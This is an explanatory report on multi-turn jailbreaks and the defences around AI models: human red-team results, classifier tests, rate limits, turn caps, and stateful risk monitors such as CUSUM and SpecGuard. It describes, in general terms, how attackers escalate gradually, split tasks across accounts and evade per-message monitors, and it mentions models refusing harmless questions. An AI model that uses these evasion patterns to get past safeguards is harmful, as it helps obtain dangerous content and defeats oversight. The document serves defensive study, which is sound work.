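# Rate limits, account flagging and other defences against people who jailbreak AI models over many turns

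## How people jailbreak models over many turns, and the defences around the model

Companies that offer AI models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are a single message. In others, the user changes approach after each refusal and asks again. According to *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated test of two Anthropic models, naive single prompts increasingly fail as models improve, but attackers who adapt to the model's refusals remain a credible threat.

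A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply to it. A session is one conversation, including the history the model sees as it writes each reply. An account is the provider's record of a customer, and it can contain many sessions. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker builds up the jailbreak over several turns in one session. Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer.

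Much of the research on stopping jailbreaks concerns how the model answers a message. Developers train the model to refuse more reliably, or they add a classifier, a second and usually smaller model that screens the text going in and coming out. A meta-defence acts on the user's access or history instead. The provider may limit how many messages a customer can send, use a record of earlier messages to judge new ones, warn or suspend an account, or check a customer's identity before restoring access. The two kinds of defence support each other. When a classifier blocks an answer, it can also record a flag that marks the message as apparent misuse, and repeated flags give the provider grounds to act against the account. Patching, in which the provider closes a newly discovered jailbreak, changes the model's answers, so it is not strictly a meta-defence, but it depends on the same monitoring.

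The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists detecting and banning malicious users among companies' safeguards, along with refusal training and real-time monitoring. All of these safeguards depend on the provider running the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and AISI points out that whoever has the weights can switch off the monitoring. The developer can no longer patch a downloaded copy and has no account to suspend.

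### The Scale AI study of 2024

By mid-2024 several research groups had published defences with attack success rates close to zero, but had tested them mainly with automated attacks that send one message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) objected that real users talk to a model over many messages, and that a malicious user would too. The team, most of them at the data company Scale AI, had experienced human red teamers (people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses) test the same kind of defences.

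The researchers tested four defences on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark that covers misinformation, cybercrime, chemical and biological harm, harassment and other illegal conduct. RR, LAT and DERTA have open code, while CYGNET is a closed product of Gray Swan AI. All four protected the same small open model, Llama 3 8B, with no filters or guard models around it. Red teamers used a chat interface and could choose among three settings for how random the model's answers were, but they could not see its internals or edit its earlier replies.

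Each red teamer had at most 30 minutes per request. If the first got only part of an answer, a second tried without seeing the earlier attempt. A human reviewer then checked every claimed success against HarmBench's criteria. When the reviewer rejected one, a third red teamer tried and a second reviewer judged the result. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the last check and could only remove successes, not add them. It rejected roughly 6 to 12% of them depending on the defence, so the human success rates are conservative.

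| Defence | Human red teamers, success rate | Six automated attacks combined, success rate | Mean time to a human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (earlier published tests) | 16.5 minutes |

The combined column counts a request as a success if any of the six automated attacks obtained an answer, so it is an upper bound on their individual success rates. Two of the six also had access to the model's weights, which the human red teamers lacked. The humans still succeeded more often on the three open defences, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. The automated scores also ranked the defences in the wrong order, since CYGNET looked stronger than RR against the automated attacks but the red teamers broke it more often.

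Tests on CYGNET also gave a small measurement of the effect of ending a conversation. On CYGNET's public chat page, the conversation stops once a detector for harmful content fires, but the red teamers used a programming interface that let them continue. Li and colleagues found that the red teamers obtained 169 of the 240 answers (70.4%) before the detector fired and another 17 only afterwards, which would have raised the success rate to 77.5%. Ending the conversation, with no further consequence for the user, would therefore have prevented these attackers from obtaining 17 of the 240 answers.

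Of the successful HarmBench conversations, 91.62% took more than one turn. The red teamers could choose how many messages to send, so this figure doesn't show how often they needed more than one. The authors suggested limiting red teamers to one message in a follow-up study.

The researchers ran a second experiment on a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology, a technique called unlearning. Few of the red teamers had any training in biology, and they found the half-hour limit too short. The researchers lifted it and stopped after a total of 240 hours of work on 43 questions. The success rate was 25.6 points higher than that of the combined automated attacks but lower than every human result on HarmBench. Skill at jailbreaking evidently helped less when the attacker did not know the subject.

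The team published a dataset drawn from the successful attempts, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, with 537 conversations and 2,912 prompts, a little over five per conversation. They withheld the model's replies and removed many items on biology, chemistry and computer security. In a survey released with the paper, the red teamers described their successes and their irritation with the defences. Several found that the models refused harmless questions, and one thought all the models were too safe to be worth using.

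Li and colleagues warned against treating the table as a direct comparison of human and automated attacks. The humans had many turns and a choice of settings, while every automated attack had one turn. Human work also cost orders of magnitude more, and a comparison at equal cost might come out differently. The zero for CYGNET came from its developers' own paper, possibly under a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message). The 30-minute limit probably made the defences look stronger than they are, since a real attacker wants a handful of answers and can spend days on them. Red teamers could also send as many messages as the half hour allowed, with no risk of losing an account. Li and colleagues suggested that future defences might explore rate limits.

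### What the extra turns contribute

A study from the same month supplied part of the missing control. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) tested disguised harmful requests that could be sent either as one message or in pieces, with nearly identical content. Across eight models, the single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the divided ones 24.1%, but the two formats often succeeded on different requests. On Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only in pieces and 8.3% only as a single message. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite tendency, and every attack that worked on it in pieces also worked as a single message. Dividing a request did not make it much more likely to succeed on average, but a developer who tested only one format would have missed many of the failures in the other.

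How an attacker uses the turns seems to matter more than how many there are. In *SoK*, a systematization of research on multi-turn jailbreaks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of pursuing the same harmful requests. On GPT-4o, asking outright succeeded for 12% of requests, and rewording the request after each refusal succeeded for 18%. Moving gradually from safe topics towards the request, over a conversation of comparable length, succeeded for 71%. The three methods ranked in the same order on three other models. On the most resistant of these, gradual escalation succeeded for 44% of requests and rewording for 9%. Counting messages therefore doesn't let a provider distinguish users who escalate gradually from those who keep rewording a refused request.

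The paper also counts 45 distinct multi-turn attack methods, most of them automated, from a search that ended in August 2026. In 2024, Li and his colleagues at Scale AI used human red teamers partly because few automated attacks worked over several turns. Software can now do much of the persistent prompting that those people were paid to do.

### Human red teaming of layered safeguards, 2025 and 2026

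Later red teaming has mostly looked for universal jailbreaks, which are harder to find than a single bad answer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies (2025) describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that a user can apply repeatedly to carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. By then, companies had placed several layers of defence between such a user and the answer, including classifiers that monitor the conversation in real time.

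AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but the effort required has increased. It tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, for biological misuse. Jailbreaking the first took an expert 10 minutes with a publicly known vulnerability, while the second took more than seven hours and a new attack. The improvement varies by type of harmful content. In the same body of work, Davies puts the time at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and it attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work the company has put into its defences.

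The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had human red teamers attack four successive versions of the company's classifiers. The red teamers tried to get the model to answer eight questions on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight to that standard.

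| Classifier system | Queries sent by red teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One check on the reply in its context | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap check first, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version built for production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

People spent about 1,736 hours attacking the production version, and its one serious failure took 30 hours to find. When the company ran it silently on real traffic for a month, it flagged 0.05% of queries. These are strong results for a system that disturbs so few users, but they rest on small counts. At the oldest system's failure rate, one would expect three or four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, so finding only one could be partly luck. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme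 found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in that row therefore reflects who took part as much as how strong the system was.

A successful jailbreak can make a model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of a kind that had evaded the oldest classifiers, Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. But AISI reports that its own universal jailbreaks gave accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards.

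In computer security, the defences have held for less time. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that it also worked in multi-turn agentic settings, where the model carries out a task in many steps with software tools. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. The security vendor Penligent, summarising OpenAI's documentation for the later GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round before launch, some within hours, and that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI had reported.

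The research organisation FAR.AI reached a more favourable result for one version of that model. In July 2026 it estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 below about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to jailbreak, and the costs for the four models differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI's result may be more favourable because OpenAI's fixes held, or because AISI's specialists are better attackers than the ones whose costs FAR.AI estimated, but the two results are not enough to tell which.

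Jailbreaking has become much harder since 2024 for a few systems and subjects, but the change has been much smaller elsewhere. Part of the apparent increase from minutes to hours comes from a change of target, since a jailbreak that works on many questions is harder to find than one that gets a single answer on one topic. AISI's comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours does not have that problem, and it shows a roughly fortyfold rise in effort.

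That rise matters for meta-defences such as account monitoring, because an attacker who needs 30 hours and thousands of messages leaves far more evidence than one who needs ten minutes. Monitoring therefore has the most evidence to use when the model is already hard to break. It has less once a universal jailbreak is in circulation, as in AISI's ten-minute case, because people can use the jailbreak without having searched for it themselves.

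### What a defender can observe

How much of a multi-turn jailbreak a provider can see depends on how much activity it monitors together. The systematization by Li and colleagues distinguishes three scopes: a single turn, a whole session, and several sessions taken together. For a provider, the last scope splits into sessions from one account and sessions from several accounts, making four in total. Joining one account's sessions requires only a stored record, but joining separate accounts requires evidence that the same person or group is behind them, a property known as linkability.

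A monitor that checks one message at a time reads the latest prompt and reply, perhaps with a little of the surrounding text, and needs no memory of the user. It can catch open requests for something forbidden and many disguised ones, but it has little chance of catching an attack in which each message is harmless by itself.

A monitor that reads a whole conversation has the best chance of detecting gradual escalation. Anthropic moved in this direction when it replaced separate checks with one check on the reply in its context, which roughly halved the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query. But a monitor limited to one conversation has no record of what the user did in earlier ones. When some of Scale AI's red teamers met a defence that produced only gibberish after detecting something, they went back to an earlier point in the conversation or started a new one.

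An account's history includes the abandoned conversations as well as the successful one. Ten attempts at the same forbidden subject on ten evenings look like a sustained effort when viewed together, even if each looks unremarkable alone. Some attacks also run several lines of conversation towards one goal and carry over what worked from one to the next. Li and colleagues argue that each branch can pass for ordinary use unless the defender looks at the branches together. To do that, the provider has to keep the conversations or some record drawn from them.

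Looking across many accounts matters when an attacker opens a new account after a ban, or when several people share the work. It also matters for decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into questions that each look harmless. If an attacker spread those questions over unconnected accounts, a provider would have to look across the accounts to find the pattern, because no single account would contain enough evidence to act on.

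Experiments support only part of this scheme. Li and colleagues ran controlled tests on attacks that stay within one conversation. They found no implementations of branching or cross-session attacks suitable for such tests, so they base their case for linking sessions on an analysis of how the attacks are built.

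## Rate limits and turn caps

A rate limit restricts how much a customer can use a service in a given period, whatever the messages are about. It needs only a counter, whereas linking an attacker's sessions requires the provider to keep records and judge what is in them. Large providers already run rate limits for reasons that have little to do with jailbreaks.

### How a rate limit works

A common method is the token bucket. Each customer has a balance of credits, which refills at a steady rate up to a maximum, the capacity. Each request requires some number of credits. If the customer has enough, the system deducts them and accepts the request. Otherwise, it rejects the request and the customer has to wait. The credits are the "tokens" in the name. They are unrelated to the tokens that a language model reads and writes, which are short fragments of text.

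A bucket with capacity C, refill rate r per second and current balance b holds the smaller of C and b + rt credits after t seconds without a request. Over any T seconds, a customer can use at most C + rT credits. Suppose each request uses one credit and the bucket refills at one credit a second. With a capacity of 60, a customer can send 60 requests at once and up to 120 in the first minute. The same refill rate allows no bursts if the capacity is one.

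Anthropic uses a token bucket for its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. A ramp limit also restricts how fast a customer's usage can grow from one minute to the next.

A provider can count every request equally towards a rate limit, or count the amount of text or computing each request uses. It can also count only certain events, such as turns in a conversation, regenerated answers (where the user asks for another reply to the same message) or requests that the model refused. The choice determines which users reach the limit first. Someone who analyses long documents uses up a limit on text quickly, while an attacker who sends short messages uses little of it. Even a long conversation may use little of Anthropic's limit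 on incoming text, because on most models text stored from an earlier request doesn't count.

### The limits that providers publish

API limits are high. Anthropic lists standard limits of 1,000 to 13,000 requests a minute, depending on the model and the customer's tier. New customers may start with lower limits while they build up a history, which Anthropic describes as part of its protection against fraud and abuse. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists 5,000 to 15,000 requests a minute for its main models on paid tiers. Customers reach the lowest paid tier by buying $5 of credit.

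Both companies say these limits are meant to prevent misuse, as well as to manage capacity and share it fairly. OpenAI's example of misuse is someone flooding the service with requests to overload it. Its limits apply to a whole organisation or project, not to each user. If a company builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model, one attacker among its customers is a tiny part of the traffic that counts towards the limit. OpenAI therefore advises developers to set their own limits for individual users, and to cut off or manually review anyone who exceeds them.

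Chat apps have moved away from counting messages. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* reported that OpenAI was about to remove the limit on text chats for its free and cheapest plans. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, everyday text messages are now unlimited, subject to safeguards against abuse, while tools such as image creation have separate limits. In May 2026, Google stopped counting prompts in its Gemini apps and began measuring the computing each user consumes, with an allowance that refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. Anthropic also sets five-hour and weekly allowances on most paid Claude plans, and says it may adjust them to manage capacity and ensure fair access.

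### Why a general cap hardly affects a human attacker

The successful human jailbreaks in the Scale AI dataset took about 5.4 prompts each. A user can easily send that many messages while editing one letter. The per-minute request limit on OpenAI's lowest paid tier is high enough to cover all 2,912 prompts in the dataset.

The figure of 5.4 understates the attacker's total effort, because the dataset leaves out failed attempts. Li and colleagues limited each attempt to half an hour, which gives a rough upper bound. A red teamer who sent a message every 15 seconds for the whole time would have sent 120. That is only four messages a minute, and no provider could set a general limit that low without blocking a great deal of ordinary work.

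A daily or weekly cap has more effect when the model is hard to break. The red teamers who attacked Anthropic's production classifier averaged roughly 114 queries an hour. At that pace, finding the one serious failure, which took 30 hours, would have required about 3,400 queries. One of Google's paid plans used to allow 100 prompts a day on its Pro model, and under that limit 3,400 queries would take 34 days. The estimate is crude, since the successful red teamer may have worked faster or slower than average, and it assumes the attacker keeps to one account. But a month's delay would give the provider time to notice the attempts.

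The same cap would fall mainly on people with no harmful purpose. When Anthropic announced weekly limits in 2025, it expected them to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. The company said in the announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that some customers ran its coding tool around the clock and that one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. Google's 2026 change affected more ordinary use. Quartz (2026) reported that paying subscribers hit the new caps after a few prompts, partly because complex requests with large files used up their allowances, and that Google loosened the rules about a week later. Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed five-hour limits on its work and coding tools for Plus subscribers, then restored them to manage computing resources. In each case, the customers who reached the limits were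 using far more computing than a jailbreak of five or six text messages requires.

### Automated attacks that need many tries

A cap matters much more against software that keeps trying variations until one works. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of success per try | After 5 tries | After 50 tries | After 1,000 tries |
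|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 9.5% |

If each try independently has probability p of success, an attacker who makes n tries has roughly an np chance of succeeding at least once, provided np is well below 1. In that range, halving the number of tries roughly halves the chance. Once the attacker can make several times 1/p tries, success is already very likely, and a somewhat lower cap barely reduces the attacker's chance.

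The period a rate limit covers matters as much as the number of requests it allows. An attack that works once in 10,000 tries needs 10,000 tries on average, which takes two minutes at 5,000 requests a minute and 200 days at 50 a day. Per-minute API limits therefore do little to stop such an attack, although a monthly spending limit can constrain it if each try is expensive.

Real tries aren't fully independent. If the model refuses a request for the same reason every time, more tries add less than the formula predicts, while an attacker who learns from each failure does better than it predicts. Many automated attacks do learn, so they need few tries. The paper that introduced PAIR, one of the six automated attacks in the Scale AI comparison, has "twenty queries" in its title. In tests reported in *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a multi-turn attack called X-Teaming averaged roughly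 eight to ten rounds of revision, in conversations of three to four turns. A cap low enough to stop that attack would also stop most ordinary users, so volume limits are useful mainly against attacks that rely on chance.

### Limits that tighten after refusals

A provider can avoid restricting most heavy users by limiting only refused requests. For example, a customer might start with ten credits, lose one at each refusal and regain one every hour. Someone who sends a thousand harmless messages a day would rarely notice the limit, while a program that triggers hundreds of refusals would soon run out of credits and have to stop.

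Growing delays work in a similar way. If the first refusal brings a wait of ten seconds and each further refusal doubles it, the user waits about five minutes in total after five refusals and nearly three hours after ten. The early delays are only a minor inconvenience to someone who worded a question badly. Programmers use the same doubling pattern, known as exponential backoff, when a service is overloaded, and OpenAI recommends it to its API customers. In that case, the customer's own software imposes the delays, to reduce traffic rather than to respond to refusals.

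These limits work best against attackers who keep rewording a refused request, but Li, Wulianghai and colleagues found rewording much less successful than gradual escalation. An attacker who escalates gradually tries to avoid refusals, so the refusal count may stay low until the attack has succeeded. The provider also has to recognise refusals, which is easy when a classifier blocks the answer but harder when the model declines part of a request in its own words or gives a vague reply.

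A limit on refusals burdens people whose legitimate questions the model tends to refuse, because each mistaken refusal also reduces their access to the model. Anthropic's production classifier flagged 0.05% of real queries. At that rate, a customer who sends 200 messages a day would be flagged about once every ten days, too seldom for the delays to build up. But flags are unlikely to be spread evenly, and a virologist or a security tester could get several in an afternoon.

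OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes a related arrangement, though it does not tie it to refusals. Business customers have virtually unlimited use of the fast chat mode, but OpenAI may temporarily restrict an account to prevent misuse. It tells the customer when it does so, and restores access if it finds no violation. Customers are therefore not penalised for heavy use alone, provided the reviews are quick and accurate.

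### Turn caps and ended conversations

A turn cap limits the length of one conversation. It could hinder gradual escalation more directly than a cap on total use, because the attacker relies on the earlier turns, and a new conversation starts without them.

Microsoft introduced the best-known turn cap in February 2023, soon after it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. The cap allowed five turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. It expected little disruption, because the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

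Microsoft began to loosen the cap within days. The Bing team's follow-up post, *The new Bing and Edge*, announced higher limits and acknowledged a lot of feedback. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) traces the increases over about five weeks, from five turns per session to six, then 15, and by 25 March to 20 per session and 200 per day. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) attributes the changes to a wish for more productive and meaningful conversations.

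Microsoft did not set its caps to stop jailbreaks, but they can be compared with the Scale AI data. The conversations in that data averaged 5.4 prompts, so a five-turn cap would have interrupted many of them, while a 20-turn cap would have left plenty of room for a typical one. Even the five-turn cap might only have led the red teamers to use fewer messages. In the experiment by Gibbs and colleagues, disguised requests succeeded almost as often in one message as in several.

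Current products are built for conversations much longer than five or even 20 turns. OpenAI sets no fixed number of messages per chat, and a conversation ends only when it holds more text than the model can use. The user can then immediately start another, sometimes with a summary of the old one. Anthropic's newest models can take in up to a million tokens on paid plans. If a user has turned on code execution, Claude also summarises earlier messages so that the conversation can continue. A cap of five or 20 turns would make these products far less useful for writing a long document or fixing a program, and it would affect even occasional users.

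A provider can avoid most of that drawback by ending only the conversations that look abusive. In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end conversations, out of concern for the models' possible welfare rather than to prevent jailbreaks. The user can usually open a new chat. The Scale AI test of CYGNET suggests that ending conversations does little by itself. Stopping at the first detection would have prevented only 17 of the 186 harmful answers that the red teamers obtained, and even that assumes the attacker does not start again.

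### Making the attacker's feedback unreliable

Many automated attacks depend on a judge, a language model that reads each answer and scores how close it comes to the harmful goal. The attacking program uses the score to revise its next message. Gong and colleagues designed D-Judge to make these scores misleading, so that the program makes the wrong revisions. The provider can use it without deciding whether any particular user is an attacker.

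D-Judge places a small language model between the main model and the user. This rewriter rewords every answer so that it keeps its meaning but tends to look more harmful to the attacker's judge. A separate check compares the two versions, and if their meanings differ, the rewriter tries again, up to five times. If the judge mistakes a harmless answer for a success, the attack may stop with nothing useful. If the attack continues, it builds on messages that only appeared to make progress.

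Gong and colleagues tested D-Judge on GPT-4o with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and five automated multi-turn attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 58.3% with no defence to 8.6% with D-Judge. The best competing defence, a model that screens individual messages and replies, reduced it to 40.4%. X-Teaming was the hardest attack to stop, and D-Judge reduced its success rate from 73% to 17%.

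Part of that result came from attacks that stopped too early. The researchers measured success by the model's original answer when the attack ended, so an attack that stopped because the judge wrongly gave the highest score counted as a failure. When they let X-Teaming continue after that score, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. In another set of tests with X-Teaming, D-Judge cut the success rate from 51.6% to 6.4% when the attacker used GPT-4o as the judge, but only from 65.2% to 34.8% with the newer GPT-5.4. Telling the judge that answers might have been reworded made little difference.

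D-Judge deliberately leaves the information in an answer intact, so a human attacker can read the answer and see whether it contains what they wanted. All the attacks in these tests were automated, so the results give no reason to expect that D-Judge would do much to stop people like Scale AI's red teamers. Gong and colleagues also expect the method to fail against prompts that an attacker has already refined on another model, because such prompts need no feedback from the defended one.

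D-Judge can make answers worse and slower for every user, however little they use the service. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, the average score fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, and the writing score fell from 9.65 to 8.25. These figures may overstate the damage, because a language model marks the answers and D-Judge is designed to mislead such judges. A test of whether answers followed exact instructions showed almost no change. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and needs 1.5 attempts on average in ordinary conversation, which would add about four seconds to a 500-token answer.

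## Detecting an attack across turns and conversations

A stateful defence keeps a record of earlier messages and uses it to judge new ones. Unlike a rate limit, which only counts messages, it can respond to a user who is moving step by step towards a forbidden subject. The simplest form covers a single session and stores only one number between turns.

### A running risk score

Suppose a classifier gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1, and the provider blocks any message that scores above 0.5. An attacker whose messages all score 0.4 never triggers this filter, even if together they amount to a request the model should refuse. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this problem conversational risk accumulation, in which a conversation becomes unsafe through several turns that would each be acceptable alone.

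*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) points out that weighted averages are unsuitable for detecting attacks across turns, because the average can't exceed the highest score of any single message. If every message scores 0.4, the average is 0.4 whether the conversation has five turns or fifty.

A running score adds up the evidence instead. After each message, the monitor calculates

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

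where x_t is the risk score of the new message, S_(t−1) is the running score before it, and k is an allowance for the risk that ordinary messages carry. The running score starts at zero and cannot fall below it. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold, h. The table gives an illustrative example with k = 0.25 and h = 0.6.

| Turn | Attack: message score | Attack: running score | Ordinary chat: message score | Ordinary chat: running score |
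|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.75 (alarm) | 0.1 | 0 |

Each message in the attack adds 0.15, so the alarm goes off at turn five. In the ordinary chat, one odd message raises the running score and the next brings it back to zero. A blatant request that scores 0.9 would add 0.65 and set off the alarm immediately.

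The provider has to set k above the typical score of harmless messages and below that of an attack. Some harmless users' messages will still average above k. If a security tester's messages score 0.3 on average, the running score rises by about 0.05 a turn and passes 0.6 at around turn 13. Long conversations on sensitive subjects are therefore likely to cause false alarms. Raising k or h would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would then detect attacks later or miss them.

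This method, called CUSUM (cumulative sum), dates from a 1954 paper by Page. For a given rate of false alarms, it detects a change with the shortest possible delay. *SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to dialogue because the risk score of any one turn is weak and noisy, while an attack produces a lasting upward trend. SafeDream first converts each score r to log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), and sets the allowance at the average log-odds of harmless conversations.

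That guarantee holds only if the scores tend to exceed the allowance during attacks and not at other times. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor against persona and role-play attacks, in which the individual messages are polite and look innocent. Of 6,000 conversations with six models, 2,526 ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised 829 alarms, 523 of them in conversations that did not end in a jailbreak. It caught about 12% of the successful jailbreaks and flagged about 15% of the other conversations. Changing the threshold would not help a monitor whose message scores barely distinguish the two groups.

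*Peak + Accumulation* got better results with a score that combines the highest risk in the conversation, how persistent the risk is, and how many categories of risk appear. The scoring uses text patterns and does not call a language model. It caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and flagged 1.20% of 10,066 harmless ones. The attacks came from a collection of adversarial prompts, while the harmless conversations were real chats with ChatGPT. The two groups may therefore have differed in wording unrelated to gradual escalation, which would have made them easier to tell apart.

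### Rules about what the user asks and the model answers

A running score does not show which events in the conversation made it dangerous. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit rules instead. Its monitor extracts up to 15 kinds of fact from a conversation. Two concern the earlier context, six the user's message and seven the model's reply. They include whether the user has stated a harmful objective, whether the user is asking the model to continue, and whether the reply contains procedural detail or an effective refusal. Text-matching programs extract these facts without a language model.

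Ten rules then specify forbidden combinations of facts. Four apply within one turn and six apply to two consecutive turns. One two-turn rule has the form F(H ∧ X G), which means that H is true in some turn and G is true in the next. H means that the user states a harmful objective, and G means that the user asks to continue and receives a substantive, specific answer. Every rule requires the model to have given real help, so a request alone cannot trigger an alarm.

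A provider can hold back each reply until SpecGuard has checked it, or run the same rules over old conversations. Each alarm comes with a record of the rule, the turns and the text that caused it, so a reviewer can check whether the alarm was justified.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall, the share of attacks caught, against the false-positive rate as the alarm threshold changes. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless example. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. Because the AUC covers every possible threshold, it doesn't show the recall at the threshold a provider actually uses. Some papers combine recall R with precision P in an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both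 are high.

SpecGuard did well on all three of its test sets, which contain 10,075 conversations in Chinese and English.

| Test set | AUC | Recall | False-positive rate | Highest recall among four guard models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 0.984 | 98.4% | 2.8% | 62.7% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 0.943 | 96.9% | 10.7% | 48.8% |
| SafeMTData, English | 0.967 | 90.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% |

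The guard models, which are language models trained to classify unsafe text, judged each turn separately, so the comparison doesn't show how they would perform with the conversation history. SafeDream, which accumulates evidence across turns, had reported 91.8% recall with a 6.6% false-positive rate on SafeDialBench under its own test conditions.

Much of SpecGuard's success comes from recognising a harmful request and its answer within a single turn. With only the four single-turn rules, its F1 score on the English SafeDialBench was 0.899. Adding the two-turn rules raised the score to 0.942, catching 172 more violations but raising 14 more false alarms. This useful gain takes little computing, as the whole process runs in about 14 milliseconds a turn on an ordinary processor.

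The false-positive rates are less reassuring because all three test sets are safety benchmarks, which are weak evidence of how often SpecGuard would flag people who are writing a novel or fixing a program. Even if the 10.7% rate held for ordinary chats, it would be far too high for automatic suspensions. Text matching also depends on wording. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the published rules could help attackers adapt, but they argue that defenders gain more because they can inspect and revise the rules.

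### Detectors that fail on real conversations

In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) showed how much a detector's results can depend on the harmless examples used to test it. They adapted GradSafe, which checks single prompts using gradients from the protected model. A gradient indicates how each of the model's parameters would have to change to make a given output more likely. GradSafe computes the gradient for the reply "Sure" to a user's prompt, then compares it with the typical gradient for prompts known to be unsafe.

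Sheta and colleagues scored each conversation by scoring groups of consecutive user messages and taking the highest score. The attacks came from Scale AI's dataset of human jailbreaks. With groups of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 when the harmless examples were 183 conversations written by a language model. It fell to 0.76 when they were 2,000 real conversations, matched to the attacks in length and taken from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. The best threshold on the artificial conversations flagged 8.7% of them but 90.85% of the real ones.

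Some of the flagged WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates or role-play tests of the model's safety. The researchers kept these because real traffic includes them. A few of the apparent false positives may therefore have been correct flags, but these could hardly account for a rate of 90%.

On the real conversations, the detector did better when it scored each message separately (AUC 0.81) than when it scored the whole history at once (0.74). The researchers attribute the gap to harmless messages diluting the signal from the unsafe one. Even the best setting caught only 51% of the attacks at a 10% false-positive rate.

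The detector failed on Crescendo, an automated attack that escalates gradually. Against 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the AUC was 0.50 (chance) for single messages. It was 0.31 for groups of three, so the detector usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary chats. The detector read only the user's messages, and in these attacks the harmful content appeared mainly in the model's replies. Results also varied with the protected model. On Qwen2.5-7B, every setting was close to chance, and using the whole history worked slightly better than using single messages.

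A monitor therefore needs a way to preserve a weak signal as the conversation grows, and reading more text does not provide one. SpecGuard's rules and Anthropic's check of the reply in context both use what the model said, which is evidence that GradSafe lacked.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

Most tests count an attack as detected if the monitor flags it at any point. To prevent harm, the monitor must flag the attack before the model has finished helping, but flagging a user's opening message may interrupt someone who has done nothing wrong.

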